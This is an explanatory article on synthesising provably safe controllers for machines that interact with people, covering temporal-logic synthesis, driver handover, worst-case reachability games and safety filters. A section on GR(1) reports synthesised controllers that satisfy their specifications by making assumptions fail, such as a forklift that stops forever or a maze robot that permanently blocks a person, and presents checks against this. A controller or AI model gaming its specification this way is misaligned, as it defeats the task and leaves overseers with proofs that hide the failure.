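# Provably safe controllers for systems that interact with people: how they are synthesised and what their proofs assume

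## What a safety proof about a person in the loop states

Controller synthesis is the automatic computation of a controller, the program that sets a machine's steering, braking or other inputs. It starts from a mathematical model of the machine and a specification, which states precisely what the machine must and must not do. It produces a controller and a proof that the controller meets the specification, so engineers call the result correct by construction. Controller synthesis draws on formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs, and control theory, the mathematics of steering physical systems.

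Safety is harder to prove when a person is part of the system. A driver who may take back the wheel, a worker who reaches into a robot's workspace and a pedestrian at the kerb can all cause or prevent harm, and no designer has equations for what they will do next. A proof is still possible, but it covers only people who behave within limits the designer has written down. Its value depends on how wide those limits are and whether real people stay within them.

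### The form of the claim

The machine, its controller and the person make up the closed loop, in which each reacts to the others over time. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, describe such a loop by a state x, which collects the positions, speeds and other quantities needed to predict what comes next, and by an update rule:

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), d(k))

Here u(k) is the controller's input at step k, and the disturbance d(k) covers everything the model cannot predict, including wind, motor wear and the actions of people nearby.

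The designer then defines the failure set F, the states that count as harm. For a racing car, *Safety with Agency* (2025) includes in F every state in which the car is off the track or touching another vehicle. The safe set contains only the states from which some controller can avoid F forever, whatever the person does within the designer's limits. It is smaller than the complement of F because some states outside F lead to failure under every controller. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a drone that has not yet crashed but is flying towards an obstacle too fast for any controller to avoid it.

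Safety results about a person in the loop then share one form. There exists a controller such that, for all human behaviour satisfying assumption A, the state never enters the failure set. With π for the controller and h for the person's behaviour:

∃π ∀h ∈ A ∀k ≥ 0: x(k) ∉ F

The order of the first two quantifiers means that the designer fixes π before the person acts. Since π is a rule from states to inputs, it can respond to what the person has done but cannot use what the person will do next. The condition A is the human assumption. It is called an action bound when it is a set of actions that the person may take in each situation.

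*Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) gives the same exists-for-all condition for an underwater vehicle in ocean currents. It explains that if the designer assumes too large a set of possible currents, no plan satisfies the specification, but if the set is too small, the vehicle may fail catastrophically. Assumptions about people carry the same two risks. A conservative assumption leaves the machine free to act in few situations, and a permissive one in many.

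In a probabilistic version, the designer replaces the set A with a probability distribution over behaviour and proves that the system stays safe with probability at least 1 − δ, rather than with certainty. This claim is weaker because, when δ is above zero, a failure may occur even if every modelling assumption holds.

A theorem of either kind is about a model. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) distinguish the abstract guarantee, which holds of the model, from the operational guarantee, which holds of the deployed system. The second follows from the first only where the assumptions are true. They also require assumptions to be falsifiable, so they excluded statements such as "the environment behaves reasonably". They found 423 assumptions in 104 papers from 2014 to 2024. More than half of the labels they attached concerned modelling, and fewer than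 6 percent concerned human behaviour. This suggests that researchers working on guarantees in general seldom state assumptions about human behaviour. The survey left out research on human interaction with such systems, so it does not show how often specialists in that area state them.

### Synthesis, verification and getting the task done

Verification either proves that a finished controller meets its specification or returns a counterexample, a run in which the system fails. Synthesis tries to construct a controller from the specification and assumption, and may instead show that none exists. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* (Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues, 2021), a roadmap for the field, ranks synthesis as the most computationally demanding way to gain confidence in a system and the one that needs the coarsest model. Testing can handle far more realistic systems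 but proves nothing about untested cases.

Both kinds of proof need an assumption about the human, so they differ little in this respect. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) used verification. They wrote a robot's decision rules and its physics as one program and proved properties of it with KeYmaera, a theorem prover. Their bounds on speed and braking are symbols rather than numbers, so a single proof covers a family of controllers. They also acknowledge that such a proof cannot show whether the model is realistic.

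Safety in this sense is separate from liveness, the property that the system gets its task done. A robot that is never switched on is safe because it never enters the failure set. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype self-driving cars that took the off-ramp when they could not find a provably safe way to merge onto a moderately busy highway. Kress-Gazit and colleagues use the same manoeuvre to argue that "no collisions" is too weak a specification for driving. Mitsch and colleagues therefore proved liveness separately, showing that their safe robot can still reach waypoints and pass intersections.

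In many designs, one component pursues the task and a safety filter checks each action it proposes. The filter lets the action through if safety can still be maintained afterwards, and otherwise alters it or switches to a fallback policy such as full braking. The drawback of a conservative assumption is easy to see in these designs, since the filter intervenes more often and the machine gets less done.

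### Who the person is

Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, distinguishes people who are part of the machine's environment, people who are part of the control algorithm and people who supervise. For a safety proof, the main distinction is between people who give commands and people who are merely nearby. A driver's steering command passes through the machine, so a safety filter can change it before it reaches the wheels, but the filter cannot change a pedestrian's next step. The proof therefore has to assume limits on what the pedestrian does, whereas its assumption about a driver often concerns ability, such as whether the driver notices a warning and can take over in time.

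Kress-Gazit and colleagues give several reasons why it is inadequate to model a nearby person as a moving object with a maximum speed. Some requirements do not show up in the physical state. For example, a rehabilitation robot must keep a patient upright without helping so much that the therapy is wasted. People also take shortcuts and pass closer to obstacles as they grow familiar with a machine, and they differ so much in age, background and ability that no model of a "typical" human exists. The roadmap grew out of a seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. The seminar's programme, *Verification and Synthesis of Human-Robot Interaction* (2019), describes the human as an autonomous agent with intentions and beliefs. Sadigh gives the example of a driver in the next lane who may slow down because an autonomous car has begun to nudge in.

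None of this refutes a worst-case theorem. If A permits every step that a pedestrian could physically take, the pedestrian's reasons are irrelevant. But if a designer has set A more tightly, based on observations of how people behave, the limit may be accurate in the first week and wrong a year later, once people have grown used to the machine.

### Why designers constrain actions and not goals

A designer could try to model people's intentions. Sadigh does this by treating a driver as someone who approximately maximises a reward function, a numerical score for outcomes, which the designer learns from demonstrations. The resulting predictions are much narrower than assuming the person may move in any way up to top speed. But a proof that relies on a guess about the person's objective must also assume that the guess is right, that the person pursues the objective competently, and that the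 objective does not change during the interaction. Sadigh warns that robots can endanger people by relying on inaccurate learned models.

An action bound avoids this chain. A proof that covers every action in a set holds whatever goal leads a person to choose among those actions, including goals nobody thought of. Sensors can also check whether a person stays within the bound. A car can measure whether a pedestrian is moving faster than the assumed limit, but not what the pedestrian wants. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes a framework in which the designer computes a strategy against a "virtual" human adversary, who uses the permitted actions in the most damaging way. The designer assumes this worst case because people's goals are unknown, not because people are expected to be hostile.

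The drawback is that the machine must prepare for moves that almost nobody makes, so some designers assume something about what the person is trying to do. *Experimental Validation of Safe MPC for Autonomous Driving in Uncertain Environments* (2023) assumes that pedestrians are rational and obey the road code. Its model keeps each pedestrian close to a path on a road map and follows every branch where paths divide. This lets the car drive past people on the pavement, but the assumption excludes jaywalkers.

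### A car and a pedestrian

A car 5 m long travels at 10 m/s (36 km/h) and can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 m to stop. A pedestrian stands beside the road ahead and may walk straight across the lane. The car can stop short of the crossing point until it is 10 m away. After that it can no longer stop in time, and at constant speed it needs 1.5 s to clear the point, because its rear must travel 10 m plus the car's 5 m length.

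To prove that passing is safe, the designer must show that the pedestrian cannot reach the lane within those 1.5 s. If the pedestrian's top speed is w, the pedestrian must be more than 1.5w from the lane when the controller commits to passing. That is 3 m at a brisk walk of 2 m/s, 4.5 m at a jog of 3 m/s and 12 m at a sprint of 8 m/s. At the 10 m mark, the controller chooses to pass if the pedestrian's distance from the lane exceeds 1.5w and brakes otherwise.

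If the designer bounds w at 3 m/s, the car will pass a person standing 5 m from the lane. If that person sprints, they reach the lane in about 0.6 s, and the proof no longer applies. A bound of 8 m/s removes this danger, but the car then stops for anyone within 12 m, which on many city streets means everyone on the pavement. With no bound on w, the car can't be proved safe in passing anyone at any distance.

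Driving more slowly cannot reduce the committed time below about 1.4 s. At speed v, this time is v/10 + 5/v seconds. A slower car stops sooner but takes longer to travel its own length, and the pedestrian can walk into its side while it passes.

Few people would blame the car for that, and a weaker guarantee leaves such contacts out. Passive safety requires only that the machine be at rest if a collision happens. Mitsch and colleagues proved it for obstacles that may move in any direction, and change direction at every control step, at any speed up to V. While the robot moves at speed v with braking power b, its distance from the obstacle must exceed

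v²/(2b) + V·v/b

The first term is the stopping distance, and the second is how far the obstacle can come while the robot stops. For the car above this gives 10 + 2V metres, or 14 m, 16 m and 26 m for the three pedestrians, measured from the car, not the lane. A further term covers the delay between control decisions. With a decision every 0.2 s and a maximum acceleration of 2 m/s², it adds 3.4 m for the walker. Slowing down does help here, since at 1 m/s the formula gives only half a metre for someone who walks at 2 m/s. But the required distance still grows with V, so without a bound on V there is again no distance at which the moving car is safe.

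A collision in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026 had much the same geometry. *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that a child ran into the road from behind a tall parked SUV, and that a driverless Waymo taxi braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the child, who had minor injuries. The example car would take 1.5 s to stop from 17 mph, and a child running at 3 m/s covers 4.5 m in that time. To rule out such a collision, a designer must either assume that nobody is hidden behind parked vehicles or make the car creep past each one. Waymo estimated with its own model that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. A failure set that contains every collision does not distinguish a 6 mph impact from a 14 mph one, though the faster one is much more dangerous for the child.

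### Why some assumption is unavoidable

If a person can cause a failure faster than the machine can prevent it, no controller is safe against all human behaviour. The designer must then exclude some of that behaviour by assumption, keep the machine out of such situations (as a fence around an industrial robot does), or count fewer outcomes as failures (as passive safety does).

A speed limit alone may not be enough either. Fraichard (2014), in *Will the Driver Seat Ever Be Empty?*, uses the concept of an inevitable collision state, from which every future trajectory of the robot ends in a collision. If a designer allows for all possible motions of the people around a robot, the region that each person could have reached grows with time until it covers the whole workspace. Every state is then an inevitable collision state, and a planner required never to collide finds no plan. Passive safety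 avoids this problem because the proof only has to cover the time until the robot has stopped, which is 2 s for the example car. Fraichard's motto is "Better guarantee less than guarantee nothing." In a later tutorial, *Motion Safety with People* (2015), Fraichard adds that no collisions would occur if every moving object were passively safe, and that people presumably try to avoid collisions too. It is plausible that people do so, but this is a further assumption about them, and it fails for a distracted pedestrian.

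Hsu and colleagues argue that a safety guarantee only establishes conditions under which a system will not suffer a specified class of failures. This is a logically sound reply to critics who say that provable safety aims at absolute safety and so sets an impossible standard. Engineers call the declared conditions the operational design domain, and these can include the behaviour of people nearby. An operator can enforce some of the conditions, for example by keeping a car off snowy roads, but cannot stop children from running into the road. The conditions on bystanders' behaviour are therefore largely predictions, and they need supporting evidence.

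Researchers have written the assumption about the person in many forms. Temporal-logic synthesis expresses it as a formula about the environment, which sometimes includes a requirement that a driver respond to a handover in time. Worst-case games allow the person any action within a bound and compute a safety value function, which scores how close each state comes to failure. Road-safety standards set numerical bounds on reasonable behaviour. Shared control relies on assumptions about what an operator can do, and statistical certificates assume that future people will resemble those already recorded. Methods that update a model of the person during the interaction assume that the person's true behaviour is among the candidate models. Other work treats the person's goals as unknown, and the newest work applies the same form of claim to chatbot users and AI agents.

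## Synthesis from temporal logic with handover to a human

Linear temporal logic (LTL) lets a designer write the specification and the human assumption in the same language. It adds operators for time to statements that are true or false at each step. The most common are "always", "eventually", "next" (at the following step) and "until", and logicians abbreviate the first three to G, F and X. Yin, Gao and Yu (2024), in *Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, write the task of reaching a goal while avoiding bad regions as

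eventually Goal ∧ always ¬Bad

The first half is a liveness requirement and the second a safety requirement. Two other patterns are common. "Always (p → eventually q)" means that whenever p happens, q happens then or later. "Always eventually p" means that p happens infinitely often. LTL has only steps, with no clock, so a designer who wants to allow a driver two seconds must first decide how long a step lasts.

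### Assumptions and guarantees in GR(1)

Synthesis from full LTL can take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Roboticists therefore often use a fragment called generalized reactivity (1), or GR(1), for which the time is singly exponential. A GR(1) specification is an implication:

environment assumptions → system guarantees

Each side of the formula combines conditions on the starting state, safety rules for every step, and liveness conditions of the form "always eventually p". The environment includes everything the controller does not set, including people, so the assumption about the human belongs on the left side.

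A coffee machine is about the smallest example that involves a person. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026) takes it from an introductory lecture by the computer scientist Rüdiger Ehlers. The machine's input is a button, and its outputs are grinding and brewing. It must brew exactly one step after it grinds, may grind only when someone presses the button, and must brew infinitely often. The designer assumes that nobody presses the button in the step after the machine grinds or brews, and must also assume that someone presses it infinitely often, since otherwise the machine could not keep brewing. The synthesised controller has three states: idle, grinding and brewing.

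### Synthesis as a game

The synthesis algorithm treats the problem as a game between the environment and the controller. At each step the environment chooses inputs that its safety assumptions allow, then the controller chooses outputs that its safety guarantees allow. A player with no permitted move loses. If the game continues forever, the controller wins when it meets all its liveness guarantees or the environment fails one of its liveness assumptions. A specification is realizable if the controller has a strategy that wins against every choice of inputs, and that strategy is the synthesised controller.

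If no such strategy exists, the specification is unrealizable. The environment then has a winning strategy, called a counterstrategy, which forces the controller to violate the guarantees. Suppose a specification has one input x and one output y. The controller may turn y on only while x is on, and must turn y on infinitely often. The only assumption is that x is off infinitely often. The environment wins by keeping x off forever.

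Tasks shared with people are often unrealizable. *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu, 2023) describes a robot that must build an arch from blocks while a person may move blocks after each of the robot's actions. The person can always take the arch apart, so standard synthesis reports failure and returns no controller.

One response is to look for an extra assumption that rules out the counterstrategy, which researchers call assumption mining. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) sets out conditions that such an assumption must satisfy, including that the system cannot trivially make it false. Automated searches can also return assumptions that are too weak or stronger than necessary. *Minimal Assumptions Refinement for GR(1) Specifications* (2019) gives an example in which the first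 assumption found by an earlier method does not make the specification realizable. For a system that includes people, a further problem is that the algorithm picks an assumption because it makes the proof work, without evidence that people behave that way.

### Calling the driver when an assumption fails

Li, Sadigh and colleagues, in *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems* (2014), found a use for mined assumptions that does not require people to obey them. Their system checks the assumptions while the car is driving and calls the driver when one fails. It has an automatic controller, a human operator, and an advisory controller that decides when the operator should take over. They started from a 2013 policy statement by the US road-safety regulator, which described cars that drive themselves under some conditions but need a driver available for occasional control. From this they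 derived four criteria:

- Monitoring: the system decides whether to call the driver from what it has observed so far, without predictions.
- Minimally intervening: it calls the driver only when necessary, which they express as minimising a cost. The cost combines the probability that the environment will force a failure with the burden of having a person drive.
- Prescient: the call comes at least T steps before any unsafe state, where T is the driver's response time in steps.
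- Conditionally correct: the automatic controller avoids unsafe states until the call and for the next T − 1 steps.

If the specification is realizable, the algorithm returns a fully autonomous controller. Otherwise, it computes a counterstrategy and represents it as a graph. Each node records the current inputs and outputs and the counterstrategy's memory state. Each edge represents one environment move from the counterstrategy followed by one legal controller response.

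A node counts as a failure if the controller has no legal reply to the next move and so must break a safety guarantee. It also counts as a failure if it lies on a cycle where the environment can keep the game forever, so that the controller never meets a liveness guarantee. The algorithm removes the cycles by merging each group of nodes that can all reach one another into a single node.

It then deletes every node from which a failure is at most T − 1 steps away. For T = 1 this removes only the failure nodes, and for T = 3 it also removes those one or two steps before a failure. A call made from any remaining node gives the driver at least T steps before any failure.

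Next, the algorithm gives each edge a weight that stands for the cost of calling the driver there. An edge into a failure node has weight 1. Any other edge has weight

penalty × distance to failure / number of legal environment moves

where the designer chooses the penalty so that the weight stays below 1. With a penalty of 0.1 and four legal moves, an edge leaving a node two steps from failure weighs 0.05, and one leaving a node six steps away weighs 0.15. The weight grows with distance because an early call makes the person drive for longer. Dividing by the number of moves reflects an assumption that the environment picks each move with equal probability. Real drivers do not choose at random, but a poor estimate here affects only how often and how early the system calls. The warning time depends on which nodes the algorithm has deleted, not on the weights.

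The last step is a minimum cut, the set of edges with the smallest total weight whose removal separates the starting states from failure. Standard algorithms find it quickly. Sadigh notes that a cut near the starting states is more conservative than one near the failures. Each edge in the cut becomes an assumption of the form

always (a → ¬ next b)

which means that when the system is in situation a, the environment does not make move b. The algorithm synthesises the automatic controller under these assumptions, and the advisory controller is a simple monitor that calls the driver when one of them fails.

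Sensors can check such a rule at every step, but not a liveness assumption, because an event that has not happened yet may still happen later, as Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues point out in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014). Rules that sensors can check may still be far too strong, as in the example with x and y that Li and colleagues use to illustrate their method. It would be enough to assume that x is on infinitely often, since the controller could then turn y on each time. The mined assumption instead forbids x to be off after any of the three possible states, so x must stay on forever after the first step. This contradicts the original assumption that x is off infinitely often. No environment can satisfy both, so the guarantee for the automatic controller is empty, and the monitor is certain to call the human eventually. Designers should therefore check that mined and original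 assumptions can hold together.

### Three cars on a two-lane road

The main example in Li and colleagues' paper is a road divided into ten squares, with the odd-numbered squares in one lane and the even-numbered squares in the other. Car A is autonomous and must follow car B, and car C is a third vehicle. Cars A and C can move up to two squares per step and car B only one. Car A sees two squares ahead unless something blocks its view. Its guarantees include that if it can see car B now, it can see car B at the next step, and that it never occupies the same square as another car.

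The corresponding no-collision rules for cars B and C are environment assumptions. The proof therefore assumes that other drivers never drive into car A, and the guarantee does not cover crashes they cause.

The specification is unrealizable because car C can get between the other two. Car A starts on square 4, car B on 6 and car C on 1. If car B moves to 8 and car C to 5, car C can block car A's view of car B one step later. For T = 1, the mined assumption is that from this starting position the other two cars never make any of three joint moves:

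| Car B | Car C |
|---|---|
| moves from 6 to 8 | moves from 1 to 5 |
| stays on 6 | moves from 1 to 3 |
| stays on 6 | moves from 1 to 5 |

If they make one of these moves, the monitor calls the driver at least one step before car A can lose sight of car B. In each excluded move, car C drives forward in its own lane, which is ordinary driving, so the assumption would often be false. The design tolerates this because the system checks the assumption, but the driver has to be ready for frequent calls.

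### What the theorem leaves to the driver

Theorem 1 in Li and colleagues states that, for any GR(1) specification and any response time T, the algorithm produces either a fully autonomous controller that satisfies the specification or a controller with handover that meets all four criteria. Footnotes add that the claim of minimal intervention holds only if the counterstrategy forces a violation as quickly as possible, and that conditional correctness holds only if every failure node is at least T steps from every starting state. The algorithm also assumes that a single counterstrategy graph is enough, and otherwise has to run repeatedly.

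The second condition matters in the three-car example because the position with car B on 8 and car C on 5 is a failure node one step from the start. The theorem therefore applies for a driver who needs one step (T = 1) but not for one who needs two.

Li and colleagues allow the human operator to be any relation between inputs and outputs, so their theorem holds whether the driver brakes, swerves or does nothing. The proof covers the time up to the call and the next T − 1 steps, but guarantees nothing after handover. To prove the closed loop safe, a designer would also have to assume that the driver takes over within T steps and then drives safely from whatever state the car is in. There is no fallback policy for a driver who does not respond. The driver's commands always override the automatic controller, whereas a safety filter overrides the driver's. Li and colleagues chose this because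 they consider it unsafe for a machine to overrule a person whose surroundings it models imperfectly.

The designer also has to supply the value of T. Li and colleagues cite reaction times of 1 to 2.5 seconds, which would be 2 to 5 steps if a step lasted half a second. If the real driver is slower, the theorem remains true but the car is not safe. A larger T would allow for slower drivers, but it makes the system call the driver earlier and can violate the side condition on starting states.

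Li and colleagues only sketch how the car could take back control, by telling the driver when it has reached a state from which the automatic controller can meet its specification again. They tested the method on small driving models without human drivers. Sadigh's thesis leaves to future work formal guarantees that include a model of the operator, and researchers studying shared control have since tried probabilistic ones.

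### Winning by making the assumption false

GR(1) synthesis has a separate defect, with or without handover. A GR(1) specification is an implication, which is true whenever its left side is false, so a controller that can make an environment assumption fail may satisfy its specification without doing its task. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a football coach who promises a win if no player gets injured, and then injures one.

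*Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016) describes a synthesised controller that met its specification by making an assumption fail. The designers assumed that the forklift's station sensor does not change while the forklift is stopped, and that the forklift eventually leaves a station if it drives forward. The controller drove the forklift forward and, if it was still at the station, stopped it forever. The sensor could not change after that, so the second assumption failed and the controller no longer had to meet its guarantees.

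*On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications* (Maoz and Ringert, 2016) presents a check for specifications that let a controller force the environment to violate the assumptions made about it. Maoz and Ringert applied the check to 79 specifications and found this defect in many of them.

An assumption is more troubling when it describes what a person is trying to do. Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, use a maze with two rows of three cells, connected only through the middle column. A robot must visit the upper left and lower right corners infinitely often. A second robot could block the middle column, so the designer assumes that it visits the other two corners infinitely often and therefore keeps clearing the way. The sensible strategy is to take turns, but the synthesis tool slugs produced a controller that waits until the second robot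 has gone up, then moves into the lower left corner and stays there forever. The second robot can no longer reach that corner, so the assumption fails, and the specification is satisfied even though the first robot never visits the upper left corner. If the second robot were a person, the controller would satisfy its specification by permanently stopping that person from doing their job.

Under the usual semantics of GR(1), the controller must keep its safety guarantees for as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions, even if a liveness assumption fails later, so it may not cause a collision just because a corner is blocked. But a player with no permitted move loses, so a controller can also win by leaving a person no way to satisfy the safety assumptions. Suppose a designer assumes that following drivers never hit the autonomous car. In a model where cars need time to stop, the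 autonomous car could brake so hard that the driver behind cannot avoid hitting it. The proof would still hold because the assumption had failed, even though the autonomous car had caused the crash.

A proof of realizability does not reveal such problems, so Conner and colleagues also inspect the controller that synthesis produces. They generate supervisors that choose a robot's next action and retry actions that fail. In some of their specifications, the designer assumes that repeated attempts eventually succeed. Some of these specifications were realizable but produced controllers that entered cycles from which the goal was unreachable. Their auditing program searches each controller for deadlocks and such cycles, and a confirmed defect blocks deployment. They compared several ways of writing the retry conditions in six settings, including a drone that they also flew. Only one way of writing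 them gave usable controllers in every setting.

### Remedies

Cooperative synthesis, as Majumdar and colleagues formulate it, adds the requirement that the controller leave the environment able to meet its liveness assumptions after any finite history. In the maze, their algorithm returns the turn-taking strategy. Its computing time grows with the square of the number of states, as in ordinary GR(1) synthesis. A designer could not get the same result by adding another GR(1) formula, because the requirement concerns which futures remain possible rather than what happens in a single run.

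*Synthesizing Cooperative Reactive Mission Plans* (Ehlers, Könighofer and Bloem, 2015) requires a possible future in which both the assumptions and the guarantees hold. In its example, ordinary synthesis produced a robot that cornered a moving obstacle, which could be a human, instead of going to its goal. A cooperative controller may corner the obstacle, but only temporarily. *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications* (Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert) likewise synthesises controllers that do not block any assumption, even where they could block one. All of these methods keep the person's options open, but the robot's task still depends on the person using those options.

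In the maze, a designer may have no good reason to assume that the other party will keep moving. Without that assumption the task is unrealizable, because the other party can stop in the middle column forever. Admissible-strategy synthesis still returns a controller, whose strategy is admissible, meaning that no other strategy dominates it. One strategy dominates another if it succeeds against every behaviour that the other succeeds against, and against at least one more. For example, a robot that waits beside the middle column and crosses whenever the column is clear dominates one that never moves.

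Best-effort synthesis applies the same idea to tasks that end, such as building the arch. De Giacomo and colleagues report that a best-effort strategy always exists, and that if any strategy is certain to win, the best-effort strategies are exactly the winning ones. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) describes how such a strategy behaves after any history. If the robot can force success, it does. If success depends on the environment, the robot succeeds when the environment cooperates. If success is impossible, the robot only keeps to legal actions. The approach suits the task better than the failure set, because a best effort to avoid a collision is not a safety proof.

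Standard synthesis also allows the controller to do anything once a person has broken a safety assumption. Bloem and colleagues give the example of a flight control system designed for fewer than 100 simultaneous arrivals, which could stop serving every plane if 100 arrive at once. One of several methods they describe for making controllers resilient to such violations is k-resilient synthesis. It produces a controller that keeps its guarantees if at most k violations occur between periods of normal behaviour, provided that these periods are long enough for it to recover. Suppose a robot assumes that the other party in the maze moves at most one cell per step. A 1-resilient controller would still meet its guarantees after a single two-cell move if the other party then kept to the limit for long enough. This suits people who make occasional mistakes, but not a driver who has fallen asleep.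 Another option is to change the controller after a violation, and *INPROVF* (2025) uses large language models to repair robot controllers in this way.

### Recent work on robots beside people

Formal synthesis for human-robot interaction has no standard model of the person. In their survey, Tumova and colleagues found work that treats the person as an adversary, a collaborator or an agent with uncertain behaviour. Other work has no explicit model of people, and the robot only receives feedback from them or gives them guidance.

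Even when the person is treated as an adversary, the synthesis has to limit what they can do. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (2026) describes a robot bartender working beside a person who may take bottles away. The paper assumes that the person cannot interfere with a second object while still interfering with the first. In one run, the person took the bottle that the robot was about to grasp. Under the assumption, the person could not then touch the other bottles, so the robot fetched one of those and poured from it. The assumption makes the task manageable, but a person with two free hands can easily break it. The robot also waits for a missing bottle, so it finishes the drink only if the person returns it.

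Gitelson, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Maximal Adaptation, Minimal Guidance*, assume nothing in advance about what the person wants. They compute two sets of rules, called strategy templates, one for the robot and one for the person. The person's template has three kinds of rule: actions to avoid altogether, actions to take only finitely often, and groups of actions from which the person must keep choosing if the opportunity keeps returning. The robot picks at random among the actions its own template allows, so if the person blocks one route to the goal, it will eventually try another. Whenever an action the person must avoid altogether is available, the robot warns against it. If the person breaks the second or third kind of rule more often than a chosen threshold, the robot asks for a specific action. The proof guarantees that the robot fulfils its task as long as the person follows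 the template, so it assumes that people eventually do what the robot asks.

Gitelson and colleagues demonstrated this with a robot arm and a person who took turns placing blocks on a nine-cell grid. The robot had to keep returning to arrangements with at least four occupied cells and no two of them adjacent. The model had about 7,000 states, and synthesis took about 6 seconds.

In a simulated cooking game with about 68,000 states, the robot and the human each had a private soup recipe. When the recipes were identical, the robot never needed to ask for anything. When they were different but compatible, up to 95 percent of runs satisfied both. When no soup could satisfy both, a suitable threshold led the two to take turns, and each got its own soup about half the time. A program that made random choices played the human, so the results do not show how often real people would follow the robot's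 requests. This uncertainty matters most for actions that the person must avoid altogether, because a single one can make the robot's task impossible.

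## Worst-case games against everything a person might do

The games of temporal-logic synthesis end in a win or a loss. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a standard method for machines that move through continuous space, also sets a controller against an opponent, but it scores each run by how narrowly the controller avoids failure. The idea comes from Rufus Isaacs, who studied pursuit and evasion at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. According to Hsu and colleagues, Isaacs replaced the question of whether a pursuer catches an evader with the question of how close the pursuer gets. The pursuer tries to minimise the closest distance between them, while the evader tries to maximise it. The best strategies in this game are also the best in the original game of capture or escape.

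When the opponent is a person, the proof assumes a bound D on their actions, and the controller must stay safe against the most damaging sequence of actions that D allows.

### The Isaacs equation

The designer first expresses the failure set as a safety margin g(x), a number that is negative exactly when the state x is a failure. A common choice is the distance to the nearest collision. The score of a run is the smallest margin that occurs in it. The safety value function V(x) is the best score the controller can secure from x, whatever the person does within D. It satisfies the Isaacs equation:

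V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) }

The outer minimum is there because the smallest margin of a run occurs either now or later. For the later part, the controller picks the action u that maximises the value of the next state, and the person picks the d in D that minimises it. The safe set contains the states where V(x) is at least 0, and the maximising u is the best safety action there. In continuous time, a partial differential equation replaces this one and gives the method its name.

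Since V appears on both sides of the equation, a computer solves it iteratively, starting with V₀ = g and substituting each result into the right-hand side until the values stop changing. V₁ accounts for one step of play, V₂ for two, and so on. The proof covers the sampled instants, and Hsu and colleagues caution that designers must separately ensure safety between them.

### A robot and a person in a corridor

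A robot drives towards a person in a corridor. The state is the gap s between them in metres and the robot's speed v in metres per step, which can be −1 (reversing), 0, 1 or 2. At each step the robot can change its speed by at most 1, and the person can stand still or step 1 m towards the robot. The robot moves at its new speed, so the new gap is s − (new speed) − (person's step). A gap below 1 m counts as failure, so g = s − 1. The corridor behind the robot is clear.

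Take v = 2. If the robot brakes to 1 and the person steps forward, the gap becomes s − 2 and the margin s − 3. If the robot stays at 2, the margin becomes s − 4. Braking is better, so V₁ = s − 3. The same calculation for the other speeds, repeated three times, gives:

| Speed v | V₀ | V₁ | V₂ | V₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | s − 1 | s − 3 | s − 4 | s − 4 |
| 1 | s − 1 | s − 2 | s − 2 | s − 2 |
| 0 or −1 | s − 1 | s − 1 | s − 1 | s − 1 |

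The third round changes nothing, so V₂ solves the equation. The robot is safe at speed 2 if the gap is at least 4 m, at speed 1 if it is at least 2 m, and when stopped or reversing if it is at least 1 m.

When the gap is 3 m and the robot's speed is 2, the margin is 2, so nothing has gone wrong yet, but V is −1, as the next two steps show. The robot brakes to speed 1 and the person steps forward, which leaves a gap of 1 m. The robot then stops, the person steps forward again, and the gap is 0.

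The robot stays safe here by retreating. A person who keeps walking can force it backwards along the corridor indefinitely, and it never gets past them.

### Who moves first and who sees what

In the Isaacs equation, the maximum comes before the minimum, so the controller commits to an action and the person then chooses theirs knowing what it is. *ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2022) calls this order crucial because it gives the opponent an information advantage at every step.

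The order of max and min makes no difference in the corridor, because stepping forward is always the person's most damaging move. It matters when a robot and a person meet head-on and each must step to the left or right side of the passage. If the robot commits first, a worst-case person steps to the same side, so max-min gives a collision. If the person commits first, the robot takes the other side, so min-max gives a safe pass. In general, max-min is never larger than min-max, so using min-max in place of max-min can make an unsafe state look safe.

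A designer who puts the minimum first assumes that the robot sees each human action before choosing its own. The standard order in effect assumes that the person can react to the robot within the same step, which lasts 0.1 s in the race-car model of *ISAACS*, faster than anyone can react. The proof still holds, because a strategy that is safe against an instant reaction is also safe against a slower one, but the safe set is smaller than it needs to be. The difference disappears as the steps become shorter if the robot's and the person's inputs enter the equations of motion as separate terms, as they do in many vehicle models.

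The basic equation assumes that the controller knows the whole state, including where every person is. Hsu and colleagues describe a version for people hidden from view, such as a child behind a parked car. It treats the hidden person as a pursuer in a game with two phases. The robot cannot see the pursuer in the first phase, but can see and avoid them in the second. A filter based on this game allows an action only if the robot is certain to detect any hidden person before a collision becomes unavoidable. The robot can therefore choose a path that gives it a better view round a corner, whereas simpler methods plan as if the robot would never learn anything new.

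### From the value function to a safety filter

Once V is known, it can check any controller, including a neural network that nobody has analysed. The filter computes the worst value that could follow the proposed action u, and decides as follows:

- if the minimum over d of V(f(x, u, d)) is at least 0, it lets u through;
- otherwise it applies the best safety action.

Suppose the corridor robot's task controller commands a constant speed of 1. At a gap of 4 m, the worst next state has a gap of 2 m at speed 1, where V is 0, so the filter allows the command. At 3 m, the worst next gap is 1 m, where V is −1, so the filter brakes.

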